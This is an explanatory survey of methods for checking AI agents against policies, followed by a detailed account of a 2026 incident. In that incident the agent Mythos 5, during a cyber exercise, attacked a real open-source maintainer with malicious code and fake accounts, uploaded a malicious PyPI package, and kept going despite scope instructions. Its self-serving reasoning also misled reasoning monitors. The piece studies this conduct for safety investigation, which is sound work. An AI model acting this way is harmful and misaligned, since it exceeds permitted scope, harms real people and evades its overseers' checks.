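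Anand and colleagues ran MANTRA with GPT-5.4 on six manuals, with sequences of up to 16 calls. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 remained after the searches and a final inspection by the researchers. The inspection found no task in which the checks and the world model contained the same invented rule. Such an error is still possible because one language model wrote both from the same text. Anand and colleagues do not claim to certify compliance with the original manual.

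None of the six language models tested on the tasks complied with the manuals consistently. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76 percent failed because the agent never made a required call. Weaker models often changed records before looking anything up.

### Turning a policy into a barrier

The same kind of rule can stop an agent before it acts. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), Mondl, Maisel and Brock of the company Sondera translated an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into code. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. In the new system, a language model writes the rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. Software checks them for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second language model compares them with the policy's text. An ordinary program outside the language model then enforces the rules, so no prompt can stop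 it from applying them.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the barrier, which blocked between 94 and 100 percent of those in which the agent tried to write to a record. A single rule that forbids all writing would score 100 percent, so this result is weak evidence of the broad coverage they claim. Most of the runs came from ordinary tasks, not attacks. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. The agents may really have broken those rules, but GPT-5.2 had drafted them for a benchmark that originally had no safety policy. Without a measure of how many legitimate tasks an agent can still finish, we cannot tell whether the barrier is thorough or unusable. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way too often.

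*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) runs small checking programs, called verifiers, while an agent works. A language model writes the verifiers from the policy in advance. At regular intervals, the system extracts the facts each verifier needs from the agent's reasoning and tool calls. If a verifier finds a violation, the agent gets an explanation and up to five attempts to correct itself. Checks normally run in parallel with the agent, but any action that changes data has to wait for the result. With these checks, the small model Qwen3-30B completed 87 percent of telecom customer-service tasks, up from 32 percent.

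In one version, the language model first states the policy in Lean, then writes the verifiers, then proves that each verifier flags exactly the violations of its rule. People then need to review only the Lean statement, not the code. The proof does not cover the translation of the English policy into Lean or the extraction of facts while the agent runs. If the extractor wrongly records that a customer has confirmed a change, a proved verifier will still let the change through.

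### Rules about order and time

Cedar treats each request separately, so it cannot easily express rules about the order of actions. Alamdari and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as $\Box$ ("always") and $\Diamond$ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. If $I$ means that a valid invoice arrives and $P$ that the company pays it, the rule that every invoice must eventually be paid is

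$$\Box(I \to \Diamond P).$$

Their method, TRAC, divides the audit between two programs. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads each step of the log and marks which events happened. A monitor then rewrites the formula to show what the rest of the log still has to satisfy:

| Step | Event | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $\Box(I \to \Diamond P)$ |
| 2 | invoice | $\Diamond P \land \Box(I \to \Diamond P)$ |
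| 3 | none | $\Diamond P \land \Box(I \to \Diamond P)$ |
| 4 | payment | $\Box(I \to \Diamond P)$ |

If the remaining formula becomes false, no later event can repair the violation, and TRAC reports it with the steps that led to it. This rule can never become false because payment could still come later, so if the log ends at step 3, the verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet". An auditor who wants to catch unpaid invoices has to add a deadline. A rule against shipping goods before payment, by contrast, becomes false as soon as unpaid goods ship.

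Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct if the labeller makes no mistakes. To test the effect of labelling mistakes, they had language-model agents deliver packages, cook and do science experiments in simulated worlds, and compared TRAC with language models that judged the whole log directly. TRAC with a small model as labeller matched or outperformed the strongest models acting as judges. The judges became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. The verdicts counted as correct came from TRAC with perfect labels, so the experiment measured the effect of labelling errors. It did not measure translation errors, because the formulas came from an existing planning benchmark or were written by the researchers.

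A version of TRAC also tries to prevent violations. It samples several ways the agent might continue and counts how many would break a rule. If too many would, it can sample a new output, remind the agent of the part of the formula it still has to satisfy, or switch to a safer model. This significantly reduced violations and mostly preserved the agents' performance on their tasks.

### Why the model gave the answer

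When Amazon's service finds an answer valid, it returns the rules that prove the answer's validity, and AWS recommends keeping them for audits. These rules explain why the answer agrees with the policy, but not why the language model produced it. The model may have applied the policy, repeated a similar answer from its training data or guessed. The solver would return the same proof in all three cases, because the formula contains nothing about the model. In contrast, the sufficient reason in the taxiing aircraft example came from checking the network itself, so changing the network could change the reason.

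Checking the model's written reasoning closes only part of this gap. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of that reasoning into logic and tests whether it follows from stated premises, since a correct answer can rest on flawed reasoning. This can show that the written argument is sound, but the model might have given the same answer without it. To test whether the answer depended on the argument, an investigator has to change what the model reads or writes and run the model again, as researchers have done with agents that misbehaved.

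## An AI agent that attacked a software project: investigation without a formula

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise in which several models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. During one run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. The model submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

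UK AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

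In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked because of this mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. No solver can check this, because nobody can write Mythos 5 as a formula, so the investigators replayed the run with changes, much as other researchers removed obstacles from the car's track.

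### Telling the model that the target was real

An agent on a long task produces more text than the model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces earlier text with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, UK AISI's technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the permitted scope and that an attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

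The team ran 25 replays with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, 225 in total. The clarifications did not reduce the attacks. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued in 25 out of 25 replays. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 out of 25.

The team also gave the same summaries to copies of the model and asked about the situation instead of letting the copies continue. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm. But the gap between answers and conduct depended on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and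 Opus 5.

A lack of information therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the replays don't show what Mythos 5 would have done if it had known these facts from the start, because even with all 16 clarifications, the summary still included the model's earlier plan, which listed the attack among the next steps.

Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's own replays from early points, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This fell to 13 percent after Anthropic edited the model's previous reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" keeps the model going.

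Anthropic had tested this idea in September 2026 on a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since.

The result can therefore depend on which moment an investigator chooses for the replay. Someone who replayed only the late stages of the attack would conclude that facts about harm make almost no difference to Mythos 5, but replays from the beginning suggest that they make a large difference.

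### Rates instead of guarantees

A single run can prove a "might" claim, as with soid. The three attacks after an explicit instruction show that Mythos 5 might ignore such an instruction, at least in a simulation. "Would" claims are harder to prove because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same summary can lead to an attack in one run and not in the next. The investigator can only estimate $p(s)$, the probability that a summary $s$ leads to an attack.

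Estimates from 25 runs are rough. Three attacks in 25 runs is a rate of 12 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 31 percent. Even 25 attacks in 25 runs don't prove that the model always attacks, because a model that attacks in 90 percent of runs would produce that result about 7 percent of the time.

More runs would narrow these intervals, but they wouldn't solve the problem of which summaries to test. If each of the 16 clarifications can be present or absent, there are 65,536 possible summaries, and the 225 replays covered at most 177 of them. Let $S$ be the set of all these summaries. Random replays estimate the average of $p(s)$, while a guarantee would have the form

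$$p(s) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } s \in S.$$

The average can be close to zero even if one summary always triggers an attack, and a few hundred random replays would almost certainly miss that summary. A solver with a formula for $p$ would find it. The set $S$ also contains only one wording of each clarification, though each could be reworded in countless ways.

Besides examining the original run, Järviniemi and colleagues tested other agents in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a similar exercise in which it could attack an outside party. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code.

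| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Observing no attacks doesn't prove that a model is safe. If Opus 5.5 attacked in 1 percent of such runs, 300 independent runs would still contain no attack about 5 percent of the time. GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because when GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, it mostly mentioned practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier.

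### Better behaviour or better guesses about the test

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 percent of the simulated runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

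A model can also recognise that its surroundings are artificial without suspecting that anyone is testing its alignment. This might *increase* attacks, because attacking a simulated person harms nobody. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were made up. Its 32 percent attack rate therefore doesn't show how often it would attack real people, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

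How often a model recognises a test doesn't show how much that recognition changes its behaviour. Anthropic also looks for such recognition in the model's internal activity, and reports that recognition appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

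### What the log can establish

The logs are the best evidence of what the agent did. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and the transcripts then showed the submitted code and the fake accounts. Investigators can check these records against what arrived outside the test system, so the evidence doesn't depend on the model's own description of its actions.

Incomplete logs can mislead investigators. After other incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Even a complete transcript may include text that the agent didn't write. When UK AISI ran its replays with summarised reasoning, apparent refusals to continue appeared in 15 to 45 percent of the transcripts, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues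 think these came from a separate model that wrote the summaries.

A single log also records only one of the things the agent might have done. In another incident that Anthropic investigated, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. The rate fell to zero when Anthropic substituted a fictitious name, so recognising the company did matter. But someone who had read only the original log could reasonably have concluded that the model reliably stops when it realises its target is real.

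### Reasons that all point one way

The model's written reasoning may not explain why it acted as it did. Anthropic treated such reasoning as an explanation in July, when it reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets in its own tests because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' writing alone didn't justify such strong claims about what they believed.

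Earlier experiments had given reason for caution about relying on a model's stated reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions. In cases where the model used the hint to reach its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent.

With Mythos 5, the investigators could also judge whether the reasons were good. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that the tested models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was itself an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another argument assumed what it was supposed to show, by reasoning that the exercise had to be solvable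 and so its designers must have planned the attack.

All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue the attack. The researchers take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning". But because the maintainer was real, we should expect more mistakes in arguments that the maintainer was simulated, whatever caused them. Two other findings are stronger evidence of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also stated more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs, a model that reviewed only the results of its actions judged that they suggested the maintainer was real.

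Anthropic found a similar pattern in the PyPI incident. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1 percent of them that way during the incident. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies didn't see the task instructions, which wrongly stated that there was no internet access. But those instructions don't explain why the model kept to this assumption through nearly 1,900 actions on the real internet.

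Such reasoning can mislead monitoring software as well as people. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found they would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk.

#### Testing whether the reasoning mattered

Investigators can use replay to find out whether a model's written reasoning influences its actions. They change the reasoning and keep everything before it the same, much as the intervention in the rock-throwing example holds Billy's rock at "did not hit" while changing Suzy's throw. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the environment was real into the internal research model's reasoning, the model stopped its attack in every replay. It stopped in 14 percent of replays with a neutral insertion and in none with a statement that everything was simulated.

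Mythos 5 responded differently in the PyPI case. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real when the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays with or without this evidence. It stopped using the original route only when told unambiguously that a particular server was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

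### Asking the model and looking inside it

An investigator can also stop a replay and ask the model what it is doing. The answer is new text that the model generates from the transcript, and it may not describe what caused the earlier action. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question and in 27 percent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 percent of the time. At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of a stable belief, but they do show that the model could recognise the danger.

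The network's internal activity doesn't depend on what the model discloses. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into short English descriptions. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took 234 actions while explicitly describing its environment as simulated. For 44 of these actions, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did.

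This might reveal a doubt that the model never wrote down, but the tool can also produce false descriptions. Some descriptions of the model's later answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on. A second tool, which measures how closely the internal activity resembles what normally precedes a given word, found slightly more signs of uncertainty where the model called the environment simulated. Anthropic considers the results from both tools inconclusive on their own. Like feature attribution, they can suggest what to test next, but they don't establish that the network would have acted differently without the signal they found.

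### Who could find out what

The people who examined these incidents had very different access to the model.

| Investigator | Access | What they could do | What remained out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the attacked project | the submitted code and messages | recognise that the code was malicious | the agent's instructions and reasoning |
| Readers of the published PyPI transcript | one complete record | compare the model's arguments with its evidence | how often the model would do the same again |
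| UK AISI | transcripts, full reasoning and the ability to run the model | replay the attack and question the model | details of its training |
| Anthropic | all of this, plus the weights and training data | inspect internal activity and search for causes in training | a definite root cause |

The people with the least access were able to stop the attack because they only had to judge the code. Explaining the attack required much more access. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks, whether or not those conclusions were true. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and that testing this idea would require information about training that they don't have.

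Anthropic has that information and still couldn't settle the question. It found biased reasoning in records of training, but the bias didn't become more common as training progressed, which counts against the simplest version of UK AISI's hypothesis. More training on alignment reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, which suggests a remedy but doesn't necessarily show what caused the problem.

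Both organisations were also investigating their own work, since UK AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the two analyses as independent, although the teams shared and discussed their findings. UK AISI is giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, transcripts and access for an outside review.

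### What a solver would need

To prove that Mythos 5 would not attack a real person, an engineer would have to encode at least the following:

- **The network and its random choices.** Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the formula would need a new copy of the network for every word, as the turbine's formula needed one for every step.
- **The rest of the world.** The formula would have to cover every reply that a website, a program or a maintainer might send.
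- **The set of situations.** No one has a formula for all the texts that would inform a reader that the maintainer is real.
- **The forbidden conduct.** UK AISI used another language model to decide which replays counted as attacks. A formula for "attack" would have to include that model or replace it with a precise definition.

The first item alone is far beyond current tools. The 2026 verification competition included tiny transformers, networks with the same basic design as language models, and even the best tool left more than a third of those instances unsolved. The competition's benchmark on sentences left out the language model itself.

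Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the procedure a trained network follows in terms a person can understand, might make larger proofs possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such explanations to prove how accurate small transformers are at picking the largest number from a short list. For four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million possible lists, so a computer can prove the network's accuracy by trying them all. Checking every list becomes impossible as lists get longer.

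The network's procedure allows a shorter proof. The network gives more weight to larger numbers in the list, then copies the number with the most weight to its output. The proof can therefore bound the possible interference from smaller numbers without running the network on every list. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, but a more faithful account of the network's procedure improved the guarantee.

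The main obstacle was the part of the network that the account didn't explain. A proof has to assume that the small unexplained effects combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. In a network with many layers, these worst-case assumptions can add up until the proof guarantees nothing. The descriptions Anthropic extracted from Mythos 5 are much further from a proof, because they give no bound on the activity they leave out.

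#### Encoding the exercise instead of the agent

A solver could have helped with a smaller problem in the same incident. Some of the instructions mistakenly barred the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network. An engineer could encode which machines can reach one another, which weaknesses the designers had planted and which machines the instructions allowed, and have a solver search for a permitted route to the protected data. The formula would be unsatisfiable, and the core would include the line that excluded the network.

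The engineer could use the same description to check whether any connection from the exercise to the public internet remained open. A proof about the network's rules would cover every action the agent might attempt through the connections in the formula. UK AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. Blocking access would have prevented the attack on the maintainer, but would not have explained it. Correcting the instructions would have been less reliable, because in some runs the agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.
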